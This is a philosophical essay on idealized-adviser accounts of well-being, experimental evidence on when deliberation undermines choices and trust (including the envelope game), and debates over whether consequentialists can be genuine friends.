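Michael Smith drew a related distinction in "Internal Reasons" (1995, reprinted in *Ethics and the A Priori*). Suppose that what you have reason to do depends on what a fully rational version of you would want. On the example model, you should do what your rational self would do in your situation. On the advice model, you should do what your rational self would want you to do, given what you are actually like.

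Smith adapts a case from Gary Watson, which Tubert (2016) sets out in full in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*. After a humiliating defeat at squash, a woman is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. Her fully rational self would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual woman got that close, she couldn't stop herself from hitting her opponent. On the example model, she has reason to go over anyway. An adviser who knew about her temper would want her to leave the court and calm down. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's essay, argues more generally that because my better self stays calm where I am tense, it would be foolish of me to copy him.

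Imitating an ideal self would be just as foolish for many spontaneous people. Imagine Nell, who is very funny at dinner because she says whatever occurs to her, though some of it falls flat. Her ideal self would know each guest's sense of humour, consider every possible remark and pick the best, and it might do this so quickly that it looked spontaneous. Nell could imitate it only by deliberating slowly, and the conversation would move on before she chose a remark. An adviser who knew this would probably want her to keep saying what comes to mind, but perhaps to avoid mentioning the host's divorce.

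The advice model therefore lets a deliberating judge tell someone not to deliberate, but giving that advice doesn't yet mean approving of the person's character. The squash player's adviser plans around her anger without being glad of it, and would presumably want her to have a better temper by next year. Nell's adviser must also decide whether she would want Nell to remain this sort of person if Nell could change.

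Much depends on which desires the adviser has to take as given. Tubert separates desires that rest on other desires through reasoning from those that don't. If I want to take the number 5 bus only because I want to go to the beach, and the bus doesn't go there, my adviser can ignore my wish to take it. She can't ignore my wish to go to the beach in the same way, because I didn't reason my way to it. On this account, an adviser has to work with a mother's love for her daughter, since the mother didn't derive it from a view about what parents should do. Smith the hospital visitor did derive his wish to visit from a view about duty, so his adviser could remove the wish by correcting the view.

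Michael Smith himself gives the rational self more freedom. He thinks reasoning well includes making one's desires more coherent and unified, for instance by adding a general desire that justifies several specific ones. He also expects all fully rational people to end up with the same desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) notes that Richard Joyce rejects this, because the desires people end up with depend on the ones they start with. Overton sees no obvious reason why the process couldn't leave some of his arbitrary desires alone, and he doesn't aspire to have the same desires as everybody else.

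Love gives another reason to side with Overton. A father wants his daughter to be happy. Suppose his adviser, in unifying his desires, has come to justify this one by a general desire that children be happy. The adviser now cares about the daughter somewhat as Railton's John cares about Anne. It could still want the father to love her in the ordinary way, but it would be recommending an attachment it no longer has. Railton's A+ doesn't have to unify his desires, so he is less likely to end up like this.

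Another objection, from *Good advice and rational action* (2000), is that people can't find out what their fully rational selves would advise, and take advice only from other people. This is a problem for a theory of how to deliberate, but it matters less to a theory of what is good for someone, because Lonnie needed fluids whether or not he could consult Lonnie-Plus.

It may be better if the adviser never speaks. Kate Manne has proposed that a person has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with her. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, replies with the case of Ms. Introvert, who is lonely after a long time alone but finds any conversation exhausting. She has an excellent reason to ring an old friend, but talking to the adviser would leave her too tired of company to want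 to ring anyone. So the conditional fallacy recurs if the adviser has to meet the person she advises. Nell would have a similar problem if an infallible voice told her during dinner to be spontaneous. On Railton's theory, her way of talking can be good for her without anyone telling her so.

### The adviser who would rather die

Railton's repair may not fully remove the fallacy. The 2007 blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* reports an example from a philosophy class. Suppose A's strongest desire is never to become stupider than he has been, and he would rather die than let that happen. A+ has the same desire but is vastly cleverer than A. If A+ were in A's condition, he would have suffered a catastrophic decline, so he would want to die. But A hasn't declined, and nobody would think that death was good for him.

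The post credits Liz Harman with two repairs. The first is to settle what the desire refers to before idealizing, so that A+ wants only not to become stupider than A is now. The second is to have A+ suppose that he is A, and always has been, and then ask what he wants. He uses his superior knowledge to answer but doesn't treat its absence as a loss. Either repair seems to work, because the problem came from measuring "decline" from A+'s level instead of A's.

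David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raises a harder version as one of four objections. His adviser needn't have any special desire about decline. Having known what it is like to be perfect, she might regard an ordinary life as people regard life after severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. She would be judging that life by how far it falls short of her own rather than by how good it is. Changing what a word refers to won't help, because the distortion is in how the life strikes her. An unreflective person would have more to fear from such an adviser than most people, because she lacks the reflectiveness that the adviser has most of.

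It also isn't clear that A+ would still care about the same things as A. The post's author asked Railton, who said that so much new information might change a person's ultimate desires. The author replies that such a change needn't be an improvement. If learning all the facts about snails happened to make people want to count blades of grass, this would only show something odd about human psychology. Similarly, a woman's idealized self might stop loving her husband after gaining complete and vivid knowledge of his digestion, but it is hard to see why that should matter to her.

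### Knowing a life from the inside

Sobel and Rosati also doubt that one adviser could understand all the lives she has to compare. Rosati thinks full-information theories try to lift people out of their limited viewpoints into a "bird's-eye perspective" that nobody could occupy. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains that you can compare liquorice ice cream with peach because eating one doesn't change your tastes. But choosing between a life spent noticing how other people feel and one spent stubbornly ignoring it means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. You would already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no character of her own from which to prefer one.

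Rosati adds that the actual person may not care what the adviser wants. To understand how a tactless woman's remarks hurt her friends, the adviser has to feel for the friends. If the woman has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to order the pie. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to a related argument of Rosati's by counting a person's ideals among her motives. This would help only if the tactless woman wished she were kinder.

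Sobel considers how an adviser might get the experience she needs. As Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 summarise his answer on the forum LessWrong, she lives each possible life in turn, forgets it so that it won't influence the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life isn't much like living it, especially for someone whose outlook has since changed completely. The procedure might also drive her mad. One could require her to stay sane, but perhaps nobody who did would be enough like the original person to speak for her. And since people's outlooks change, each person would have many idealized selves, at different ages, who gave conflicting advice.

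An unreflective life is a difficult case for an idealized adviser, because she remembers being absorbed in a game alongside everything she knows about games, herself and the other lives she might have led. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Devotion to one person may depend on such limitations. Being devoted to a husband partly means having met only so many people and having stopped looking, but the adviser has in some sense met everyone.

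Norlin points out that Rosati has shown only that an ideal adviser is difficult to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also suggests limiting the adviser to what the person herself is capable of knowing. Rosati might accept this, since she speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person has the available information and is free of emotional distress. Such an adviser would be much closer to Nell and would understand her better. The adviser would also know less and would still be calm, the state of mind that romantics distrust.

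Muehlhauser and crazy88 prefer a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. It would replace the single adviser who has lived every life with several versions of the person, developed from different starting points, who vote and trade with one another. No one would need amnesia, and some members could have lived unreflectively. They concede that no member could compare her own life with all the others, and that a badly chosen parliament might be full of people whose lives had driven them mad. They also doubt that a parliament would answer the worry about being better off dead. Voting and trading are also reflective activities, so a member who had lived on impulse might speak well for her kind of life and still lose to colleagues who had spent theirs planning.

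Some writers on coherent extrapolated volition argue that a method of finding out what people value can be useful without being perfect, whereas a definition of value must always be right. The indirect reply may need even less. Its defenders have to compare a life that includes love and absorption with a life of constant checking, and most people have some experience of both. Someone who laughed helplessly at lunch can think about it that evening without having become a different person. The gap between those two states is much smaller than the gap between a lifetime of noticing other people's feelings and a lifetime of ignoring them.

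The gap is wider for someone who has never wondered whether her love was justified. An adviser who has wondered can't return to that state, and her memory of it may mislead her. She might look down on it, as Sobel fears. She might also envy it, as adults envy children, and forget how often the unreflective person was frightened or wrong. So her approval of an unreflective life would be no more trustworthy than her contempt for it.

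## Since 1991: experiments on when deliberation does harm

Anyone who advises people to live unreflectively assumes that they would do worse if they examined their feelings more often. Philosophers supported this factual claim mostly with individual examples, either real, such as Mill's life, or invented, such as Railton's tennis player. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of it in experiments using strawberry jam, posters, film clips and small sums of money.

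### Giving reasons for a preference

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate five brands of strawberry jam. Trained tasters at *Consumer Reports*, an American product-testing magazine, had already ranked these brands, which ran from the best in their test to nearly the worst. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. The students who gave no reasons agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of about 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the students who gave reasons, the average correlation was about 0.11, close to no agreement.

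In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggested that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong features, and that evaluating every attribute makes the options look more alike.

This fits the romantic's suspicion that calm people attend to what they can put into words. A student who has to explain why she likes a jam might say it is chunky, because that is easy to say, and then rate it as if chunkiness mattered to her. But experts can't settle which jam she enjoys, so she may have made no mistake if she ends up preferring one they dislike.

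Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that giving reasons can improve people's attitudes by making them better informed and less impulsive. They looked for harm in how people later felt about their choices. Students could take home one of several posters, some of them reproductions of famous paintings and others humorous. About 36 percent of the students who had given reasons took a humorous poster, compared with about 5 percent of those who hadn't. When the experimenters phoned about three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others.

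This is better evidence for the indirect reply, because the students were judging their own choices after living with them. Like Railton's timid employee, they made a worse decision by reasoning about it. But they had spent only a few minutes on it, and someone who thought about the posters for a week might have chosen well. The students also had to explain a preference, which is different from judging whether it meets a standard.

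Researchers have run similar studies with dating couples. In one that Wilson and colleagues cite, Seligman, Fazio and Zanna (1980) had people complete sentences about why they went out with their partners. Some sentences prompted them to mention external rewards, and others to mention what they enjoyed about the relationship itself. People who had just listed external rewards reported less love and thought marriage less likely. In a 1984 study by Wilson and other colleagues, some participants analysed why their relationship was going as it was. What they then said about the relationship predicted whether it would last less accurately than what the other participants said.

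These studies bear much more directly on love than the jam experiment does, but they measure what people say just after filling in a questionnaire. A woman who gives her love a lower rating after listing the restaurants her boyfriend takes her to may love him as much as before. The 1980 result also depended on which reasons people gave, so it doesn't show that all reflection on love is harmful.

### Trying to be happy

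Mill's warning about happiness could apply to people who try to be happy or to people who keep checking whether they are. Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein (2003) tested both in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating*. They played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, asking some to make themselves feel as happy as possible and others to report their happiness continually. Both groups ended up in a worse mood than people who simply listened. However, it is probably harder to make yourself feel happy during a ballet score about human sacrifice than in more pleasant settings.

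The same paper describes a survey of 475 people about New Year's Eve 1999. People who expected to enjoy themselves most and went to the most trouble tended to be more disappointed. This is weaker evidence, because people with high hopes are easier to disappoint whether or not they are pursuing happiness.

In one study in *Can seeking happiness make people unhappy?* (2011), Iris Mauss and colleagues led some of 69 women to value happiness more by having them read a made-up newspaper article praising its benefits. The women then watched a film clip. After a cheerful clip, which gave them good reason to be happy, those who had read this article felt less happy than those who had read a different one, apparently because they were disappointed not to feel happier. After a sad clip, the article made no such difference.

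Felicia Zerwas and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the pursuit of happiness*, separated wanting to be happy from worrying about it. Across three studies with about 1,800 participants, people who worried about how happy they were had lower well-being, partly because they felt bad about their own feelings. Valuing happiness highly was not associated with lower well-being. These findings are correlational, and unhappy people have more cause to worry about happiness. But they suggest that a person can have happiness as a goal without making herself less happy, as Railton's sophisticated hedonist needs to do, if she can avoid judging her experiences against that goal.

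### The envelope game

Other people may also think less of someone for deliberating. Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro (2013) had people read about men who found lost wallets. Readers judged a man more favourably if he returned the wallet at once than if he thought it over first. If he kept the wallet, they judged him more harshly for deciding quickly. A quick decision suggests that he had no mixed feelings, which is to his credit only if he does the right thing.

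*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) offers a mathematical explanation of why people trust those who help without calculating. They observe that people are impressed by a colleague who immediately agrees to proofread a paper and suspicious of one who first asks how many pages it has. The second may well agree this time, but might refuse next time.

Their model is a game for two players, here called Vera and Tom. In each round, Vera receives a sealed envelope with a note of how much she could gain by defecting that round. She can look inside or leave it sealed, and then she either cooperates or defects. Tom sees whether she looked and what she did, then stays or leaves. If he stays, they play another round with probability *w*.

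When Vera cooperates, she gets *a* and Tom gets *b*. When she defects, Tom gets *d*, a loss. Her payoff from defecting is a low temptation, *c*<sub>l</sub>, with probability *p*, and otherwise a high one, *c*<sub>h</sub>. Both temptations exceed *a*, and the low one is more common.

Suppose that cooperation pays each of them 1 a round and that the probability of another round is 0.8. The temptation is 2 with probability 0.7 and 10 otherwise, and Tom loses 5 whenever Vera defects. A relationship in which Tom stays and Vera always cooperates then lasts five rounds on average, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, and is worth 5 to each of them. Three conditions have to hold for looking to matter:

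- Tom must do worse with a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low than with no partner, so *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* must be below 0. Here it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8.
- The relationship must be worth at least as much to Vera as an average temptation, so *a*/(1 − *w*) must be at least *pc*<sub>l</sub> + (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>h</sub>. Here the relationship is worth 5 and the average temptation is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4.
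- The relationship must be worth less to her than the high temptation. Here 5 is less than 10.

The example meets all three. The table gives the total that Vera and then Tom can expect under two policies Tom might adopt.

| What Vera does | Tom leaves if she looks or defects | Tom leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Looks, and cooperates anyway | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
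| Looks, and cooperates only when the temptation is low | 3.7, −0.8 | 8.4, −1.8 |
| Always defects | 4.4, −5 | 4.4, −5 |

If Tom doesn't mind her looking, Vera does best by opening every envelope. When she finds a 2, she cooperates, because a relationship worth 5 is better. When she finds a 10, she takes the money. She can expect 8.4 in total, but Tom can expect to lose 1.8 and would have done better never to have met her. He therefore has good reason to leave anyone who looks. Under that policy, he leaves if Vera looks, even if she then cooperates, and the best she can get by betraying him is 4.4. So she leaves the envelopes sealed and collects 5. Neither of them can then do better by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

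By not looking, Vera passes up some large gains, including a temptation worth 10 once or twice in a relationship of average length. But she never has to choose between Tom and a temptation she knows is worth 10. She only has to resist the average temptation, which is small enough to refuse.

The result depends on the numbers. If the probability of another round fell to 0.75, the relationship would be worth only 4, less than the average temptation, and Vera would do better to betray Tom at once. If the high temptation were 4 instead of 10, she would never want to give in, so Tom could let her look. If he lost only 2 when betrayed, he would do slightly better with an unreliable partner than with none. Hoffman and colleagues also find that it is always an equilibrium for one player to defect every time and the other to leave every time, so two people are not guaranteed to reach the better outcome.

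Vera doesn't need to understand any of this. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which strategies that earned more became more common, as they might through evolution or imitation. Some populations settled on cooperating without looking. A person who grew up in one might simply feel that looking was wrong. This matters for the indirect reply because someone who kept the envelope sealed to earn Tom's trust would already be calculating, though about a different question.

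### Ten pence and a chance to look

The model predicts that people who don't look at the cost of helping are more trustworthy, that others trust them more, and that people look less when someone is watching. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested these predictions in two experiments with money. In one, participants could check the exact cost before they decided whether to help. In the other, the experimenters recorded how long participants thought about the cost. The paper reported support for all three predictions in both.

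FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, and it failed. The attempt was part of Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues' *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), which repeated one central finding from each of 26 online experiments, with samples averaging 3.5 times the original size. Fourteen findings replicated. The new effects averaged 45 percent of the original size across all 26, and close to zero in the twelve failures. Because the project tested only one finding from each paper, its failure to replicate one of Jordan and colleagues' results doesn't settle whether the others would replicate.

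*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) reports a larger study of five experiments with 13,073 people in Britain. One experiment, with about 2,600 participants, repeated the cost-checking test. A participant with ten pence read that one player had cheated another, and she could pay to give the victim 15 pence. She knew this would cost her between nothing and ten pence, and she could check the exact cost, which was always five. Then an observer decided how much of his own ten pence to entrust to her. The experimenters tripled that amount, and she decided what share to give back.

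When nobody could see whether they checked, 78 percent of participants did, compared with 69 percent when the observer would know. Helpers who hadn't checked returned 48.7 percent of the money, compared with 43.5 percent for those who had, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. So not checking was a sign that a helper would return more, and some people seem to have known that it looked good.

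It is less clear whether observers rewarded helping without checking. They entrusted 63.4 percent of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 60.6 percent to those who had, a gap that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.13). Among observers who had understood the instructions best, the gap was 5.6 points and statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). A Bayesian analysis that Engeler and Raihani had planned in advance also gave some support to a real difference. But Vera keeps her envelopes sealed only because Tom will leave if she opens one, and withholding three percent of one's money is a much milder response than leaving.

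The helpers also chose for themselves whether to check. The more generous ones may have been less interested in the cost. If so, forbidding everyone to check wouldn't make anyone more generous. A similar selection problem could arise in an earlier study of quick decisions. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly. Their comparison left out people who broke the time limit, and those who manage to decide in time may differ from those who don't. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories (*Registered Replication Report*, 2017). Their results were consistent with this kind of selection and with no causal effect of time pressure on cooperation.

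This makes such findings hard to use in support of the indirect reply, which recommends that people become less calculating because more good will come of it. Evidence that good people calculate less doesn't show that this is what made them good.

### From reputation to love

Hoffman and colleagues think their model also explains love. People in love don't keep comparing their partners with the alternatives, so their partners can rely on them even in sickness. The economist Robert Frank had argued in 1988 that love works as a commitment: someone visibly in love today can't defect tomorrow. Critics replied that someone could evolve to be in love today and defect anyway. Hoffman and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that people can't look while appearing not to. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown this for love.

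Other experiments bear more directly on friendship. People take offence when a close friend immediately repays a kindness, but not when a stranger does. They also judge a friendship less close if the friends repay each other straight away. This fits the model, since a friend who repays a kindness at once seems to be keeping track of favours. It would also fit the simpler view that people dislike being treated as strangers.

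Their account of love predicts that a single large temptation shouldn't end a person's love if she isn't looking, but that a lasting change in her prospects might, such as unexpected success that brings her many new admirers. Researchers could test this by following couples for years, which none of the experiments with wallets or pence did.

Even if the model is right about love, a reflective standard might not approve of everything the model explains. Not looking is good for Vera and Tom, but it may harm other people. Hoffman and colleagues say that with taboos, such as bans on euthanasia, people gain trust by refusing even to consider an exception, while the rigid rule harms society as a whole. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a more recent signalling model, in which people can earn trust through sacrifices that benefit nobody. When loyalty is in doubt, observers may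 demand such sacrifices even from people with a legitimate excuse for not making them. A consequentialist would have good reason to want this practice to end.

The model also explains less about the hospital visitor than it seems to, because Vera looks at what she could gain for herself, whereas the visitor in Chappell's version calculates where he can do the most good. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people want politicians to weigh the downsides for the public carefully and to be less strategic about the downsides for themselves. Engeler and Raihani tested something similar by letting helpers check how much good their help would do. Observers entrusted 61.5 percent of their money to helpers who checked and 63.1 percent to those who didn't, not a significant difference. So people may have no general objection to someone who calculates the benefits to others. A patient might still mind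 it very much in a visitor, because he wanted a friend and not just someone he could trust.

Parental love fits the model even less well. In the model, not looking benefits a player because the other player is watching and can leave. A baby can't tell whether her mother has considered the alternatives, and an older child with a fever can't leave for another mother. If these children are better off when their mothers don't calculate, the reason must be something other than the trust Vera earns from Tom.

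## Since 1991: whether love can depend on reflective approval

Railton thought Juan could really love Linda even though he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. People who press the condition objection disagree. Since 1991 philosophers have argued about this mostly by discussing friendship, which people can enter and leave more freely than parenthood.

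### "Only so long as"

Kapur (1991), in *Why It Is Wrong to Be Always Guided by the Best*, puts the objection in a strict form. In what she calls end friendship, people love their friends for who they are and not mainly for what the friendship brings. Nobody else can replace such a friend, because nobody else has her character and way of seeing things. Kapur imagines someone abandoning a friend with the apology "Sorry dear, there are more drowning on this end." She argues that in an end friendship you can't be ready to give up your friend just because other people need you more.

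William Wilcox argued in 1987 that people couldn't psychologically combine Railton's counterfactual condition with real commitment to a friend. Kapur is willing to suppose that they could, since a sophisticated consequentialist has to act against her friends so rarely that her loyal habits might well survive. But Kapur thinks the two commitments still contradict each other.

Kapur's example is a society divided into two religious camps, each convinced that the other is full of heretics. A woman has a friend on the other side, and their friendship is causing tension and violence. A consequentialist wouldn't have to end it, since giving in to prejudice may do more harm in the long run. But if ending it would do less harm, Kapur says, the woman would on this view have no moral reason even to hesitate. She could regret losing her friend, but she couldn't give her own loss any moral weight.

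Until that happens, the woman has two attitudes to her friend. She values her out of friendship, but as a consequentialist she approves of doing so only while it does the most good. If she isn't deceiving herself, she has to combine these attitudes, and she then values her friend "so long, but only so long, as valuing you thus promotes the overall good". Kapur concludes that the woman is treating the friendship as a means, and thinks it makes no difference if she judges acts by the dispositions behind them. Such a consequentialist would call Juan's extra trip to see Linda right, where Railton called it wrong, but she would still want to replace any disposition that stopped doing the most good.

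The argument moves too quickly from "only so long as" to "as a means". A woman might visit her brother every Sunday only so long as someone can look after her children, but she doesn't visit him in order to have them looked after. A condition can limit what someone does without being her reason for doing it. Railton meant roughly this when he separated the strength of a commitment from its structure.

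Kapur makes a better argument in reply to the claim that any morality short of absolutism will sometimes require someone to give up a friend. She agrees, but objects that consequentialism makes the moral worth of a friendship depend entirely on its total consequences. She thinks friendship has moral worth of its own, because generosity, honesty and fairness are part of being a friend. On her view, the woman in the divided society might still have to end the friendship, but she would have a moral reason not to, and that reason would still count for something even when other reasons outweighed it.

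Railton can also say that the world loses something when the friendship ends, since he counts friendship as good in itself. But on his theory an equally good friendship between two strangers would make up for the loss.

Byron (2002), in *Consequentialist Friendship and Quasi-instrumental Goods*, argues more cautiously that love and affection may move a consequentialist, but she must act as if she valued her friends merely as instruments. He calls this way of valuing people quasi-instrumental. Her friends would usually see no sign of it, so the charge depends on what she would do in the less common cases where it would show.

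### The terms on which a friend would leave

Cocking and Oakley also look beyond motives, arguing that relationships differ partly in their governing conditions, the terms on which people would enter or leave them. In a later book, they say that a doctor could be very admirable even if he would stop treating patients once the work no longer paid for his passion for opera. Few people would want a friend on those terms.

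In Cocking and Oakley's main example, a philosopher befriends a famous professor to advance his career. Once they are friends, he isn't thinking of his career or moved by ambition when he helps the professor or enjoys his company. But he is disposed to end the friendship if it stops serving his career. Cocking and Oakley think a consequentialist friend is in a similar position, since he would leave if the friendship stopped serving the general good. If they are right, Railton can fully answer the motive objection and still not have described a friend.

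Baker and Maguire agree that something is wrong with this friendship, but they think something is right about it too, because the philosopher really does care about the professor. If the friendship stopped being useful, he might have to work hard to care less and start cultivating the deans.

The comparison is also unfair to Juan in one respect. The professor would probably be hurt to learn that his friend's loyalty depended on career prospects, because this would show that his friend put ambition first. Juan's loyalty depends on what he owes to everyone else, which Linda might not like either but could respect.

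### Conditions that friends accept

Most friendships have conditions of some kind. Baker and Maguire mention that you might end a friendship if you discovered that your friend was a serial killer, if he had an affair with your spouse, or if neither of you enjoyed it any longer. Being willing to end a friendship in such cases doesn't spoil it if none of them has happened.

Zyglewicz (2016), in *Can a Consequentialist Be a Good Friend?*, shows how hard it would be to care about a friend unconditionally. He considers a test on which a friendship is instrumental if there is any benefit without which you would stop caring about your friend. By this test, a friendship is instrumental if you want your friend for sex or for your career, but also if you want her for her wit or her brains. If you take away everything you might like about her, what remains has no qualities at all, and it is hard to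 see how anyone could be friends with that.

So the critics need to explain why some conditions are worse than others. They can explain the serial killer case fairly easily. If you love your friend for her character, as Kapur thinks you do, then finding out that she has been killing people shows that you were wrong about the person you loved, so the condition comes from the love itself. The consequentialist's condition, by contrast, could fail while his friend stayed the same. In Railton's example, a worse drought in a distant village might be enough to make it fail.

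But friends also accept conditions that have nothing to do with either of them. Baker and Maguire describe an epidemiologist who specialises in a rare disease, in the days before long-distance communication. She and her friend both know that she might have to move overseas at short notice and stay there indefinitely. They won't buy a house together, and they can't commit to each other beyond a certain degree. But they can still meet a couple of times a month, help each other out, and celebrate or commiserate together. It seems wrong to deny that they are friends.

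This is the best case for the consequentialist, but it doesn't fully support his view. An outbreak would take the epidemiologist away from her friend, but she could go on missing her for years, and nobody would think she ought to stop. Juan's condition also applies to his feelings. If the less devoted life did more good, he would have to try to love Linda less. Many people could forgive a husband who had to leave much more easily than one who tried to care less.

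### Testing the disposition to have friends

Mason tries to protect individual friendships by applying the standard only to a person's general disposition toward friendship. A consequentialist who was ready to drop any friend as soon as she could do more good elsewhere would make her friends distrustful, and her friendships would lose much of their value. Mason argues that if real friendships are worth having, a consequentialist should instead be disposed to commit herself fully to her friends and stop asking whether each friendship is worth it.

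Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose Ruth has five friends, and the time she gives to each would do 8 units of good if she spent it on charity work. Four of the friendships do 12 units of good each. The fifth, with a man who has become dull, does only 5. Ruth does 53 units of good if she keeps all five friends and 40 if she has none. She could apparently raise the total to 56 by dropping only the dull friend. But if she is the sort of person who drops friends for being dull, the other four will notice. If each of those friendships is then worth 9 instead of 12, her total falls to 44. So a consequentialist has reason to want Ruth to be someone who doesn't drop dull friends.

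The numbers also show why the dull friend is safer under Mason's proposal. His friendship has to be justified on its own when Ruth tests each friendship, whereas the other four help to justify it when she tests her disposition to have friends. But this protects him only if the others mind enough about his being dropped. If each of their friendships lost less than three-quarters of a unit, Ruth would do more good by dropping him.

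In Mason's version the condition still applies, but only in unusual circumstances. Woodcock (2010), in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, recounts Mason's example of Sam, who catches a disease that makes him violent, aggressive and a pathological liar. Sam should give up the disposition to have friends, because having them no longer does any good. In a note, Byron says that Sam reminds him of Nel Noddings's complaint about people who put principle above person, since Sam must do what his principles dictate even if he is motivated not to. That comparison seems a little unfair, since Sam might keep away from his friends because he loves them.

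Conee (2001), in *Friendship and consequentialism*, is more optimistic than Mason. He argues that every argument for a conflict between act-consequentialism and genuine friendship fails, and that the theory encourages its reasonable adherents to be "tremendously good friends". But the ambitious philosopher also has every encouragement to be a good friend to the professor, and Cocking and Oakley object to where that encouragement comes from.

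### The friend who wants help with a crime

Mason's proposal may protect friendships too well. Card (2004) imagines a friend who is drawing him into a life of crime and drug use, and whom he can't help by staying. He should obviously end the friendship. But if only his general disposition has to meet the standard, he would end it only after deciding that he shouldn't have friends at all. Woodcock adds the case of a friend in financial trouble who asks for help embezzling money from innocent investors.

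Byron similarly points out that the disposition must have conditions of its own, since some friendships are too harmful to be justified even as part of the best disposition. He contrasts Mason with Gauthier, who did say when a constrained maximizer should keep a bargain. She should keep it if she would benefit from everyone complying and she expects enough others to comply for her to gain something.

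Matthew Tedesco tried to rescue the proposal in 2006. He argued that the disposition favours only relationships with the features that make friendship valuable, such as love and respect. On his view, people leave the embezzler without moral calculation, because he doesn't offer the kind of friendship they value. This would help the indirect reply, since love would then have its own limits. Woodcock doubts Tedesco's claim, because the friend who keeps you going may also give you a reason to do something wrong.

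Woodcock thinks Mason wrongly assumes that people must either evaluate all their friendships or never evaluate any. He recommends that a consequentialist reconsider particular friendships often enough to avoid doing indefensible things for her friends, but not so often that she can't commit herself to them. Ruth's numbers support him if we suppose that her fifth friend may be an embezzler whose friendship does 20 units of harm, and that her other friends wouldn't worry if she dropped only embezzlers.

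| Ruth's disposition | Good done if the fifth friend is dull | Good done if he is an embezzler |
|---|---|---|
| Has no friends | 40 | 40 |
| Keeps every friend | 53 | 28 |
| Drops any friend worth less than 8 | 44 | 44 |
| Drops only friends who do serious harm | 53 | 56 |

The last disposition does at least as well as any of the others in both cases. In the second row, the embezzler does so much damage that Ruth would do better with no friends than with all five, which is the absurd choice Card complains about.

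Ruth still has to notice which kind of friend she has, and she can't rely on her standard to decide when to check. By that standard, she could usually do more good than she does by seeing a friend, so she would have to reconsider all the time. Woodcock compares her to a soldier trained to be reluctant to question orders. If the soldier consulted military standards about whether to question a particular order, they would require her to obey. She needs an intuitive sense that something about the order is badly wrong.

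This could easily become the kind of monitoring that Woodcock thinks friendship can't survive. His answer draws on Pettit's idea of a trigger, which leaves critical thinking dormant until something unusual happens. Drivers at a red light don't count the seconds, and most couldn't say how long the light should last, but they stop daydreaming if it takes too long. If people can be alert to trouble in their friendships in the same way, they don't need to monitor them. Woodcock offers this only as an anecdote, and trouble in a friendship is usually harder to notice than a faulty traffic light.

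Woodcock also doubts that everyone needs friends in order to do good. According to colleagues, the American consumer campaigner Ralph Nader has very few close relationships. In 1977 he publicly attacked Joan Claybrook, who had once worked for him, because she supported giving carmakers more time to install air bags. When Woodcock wrote, Nader had been campaigning for over fifty years and showed no sign of burning out. Kapur had already suggested that if most people are loyal to their friends, friendship as an institution is secure, and more good might come of having a few "Consequentialist Guardians" who are ready to sacrifice theirs. A reflective standard based only on total good might then support friendship for nearly everyone but require some people to do without it. Nader is only one example, though, and Woodcock points out that even he grew up in a stable and caring family.

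### Three tests for a theory with levels

Baker and Maguire ask whether the levels in levelled consequentialism stay separate, whether friends are still alienated from each other at the higher level, and whether the person ends up alienated from herself.

The levels would collapse if a woman visited her friend in hospital because the friendship belonged to a useful disposition. Baker and Maguire are optimistic that the levels can stay separate. They cite Rawls's example of punishment and the way people reason differently as teachers, parents and friends, switching between these roles without much trouble. But some levels do collapse. Rawls distinguished the rules of a practice from summary rules, which just record what has usually worked. Someone who follows a summary rule has no reason to stick to it once she sees that it won't work this time. Baker and Maguire say that philosophers still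 need to work out which levels collapse.

Baker and Maguire find the second test harder to judge. The ambitious philosopher fails it, at least by a familiar ideal of friendship, but the epidemiologist's case shows that some outside moral conditions are acceptable. Conditions also seem less troubling the higher the level at which they apply. Suppose the philosopher would never drop the professor to advance his own career, but would change his whole approach to friendship if it stopped serving his ambitions. Suppose too that the professor has friends only because he wants people to think him generous, and that each knows this about the other. Baker and Maguire think the two sound vicious but not necessarily alienated from each other, because they do care about each other.

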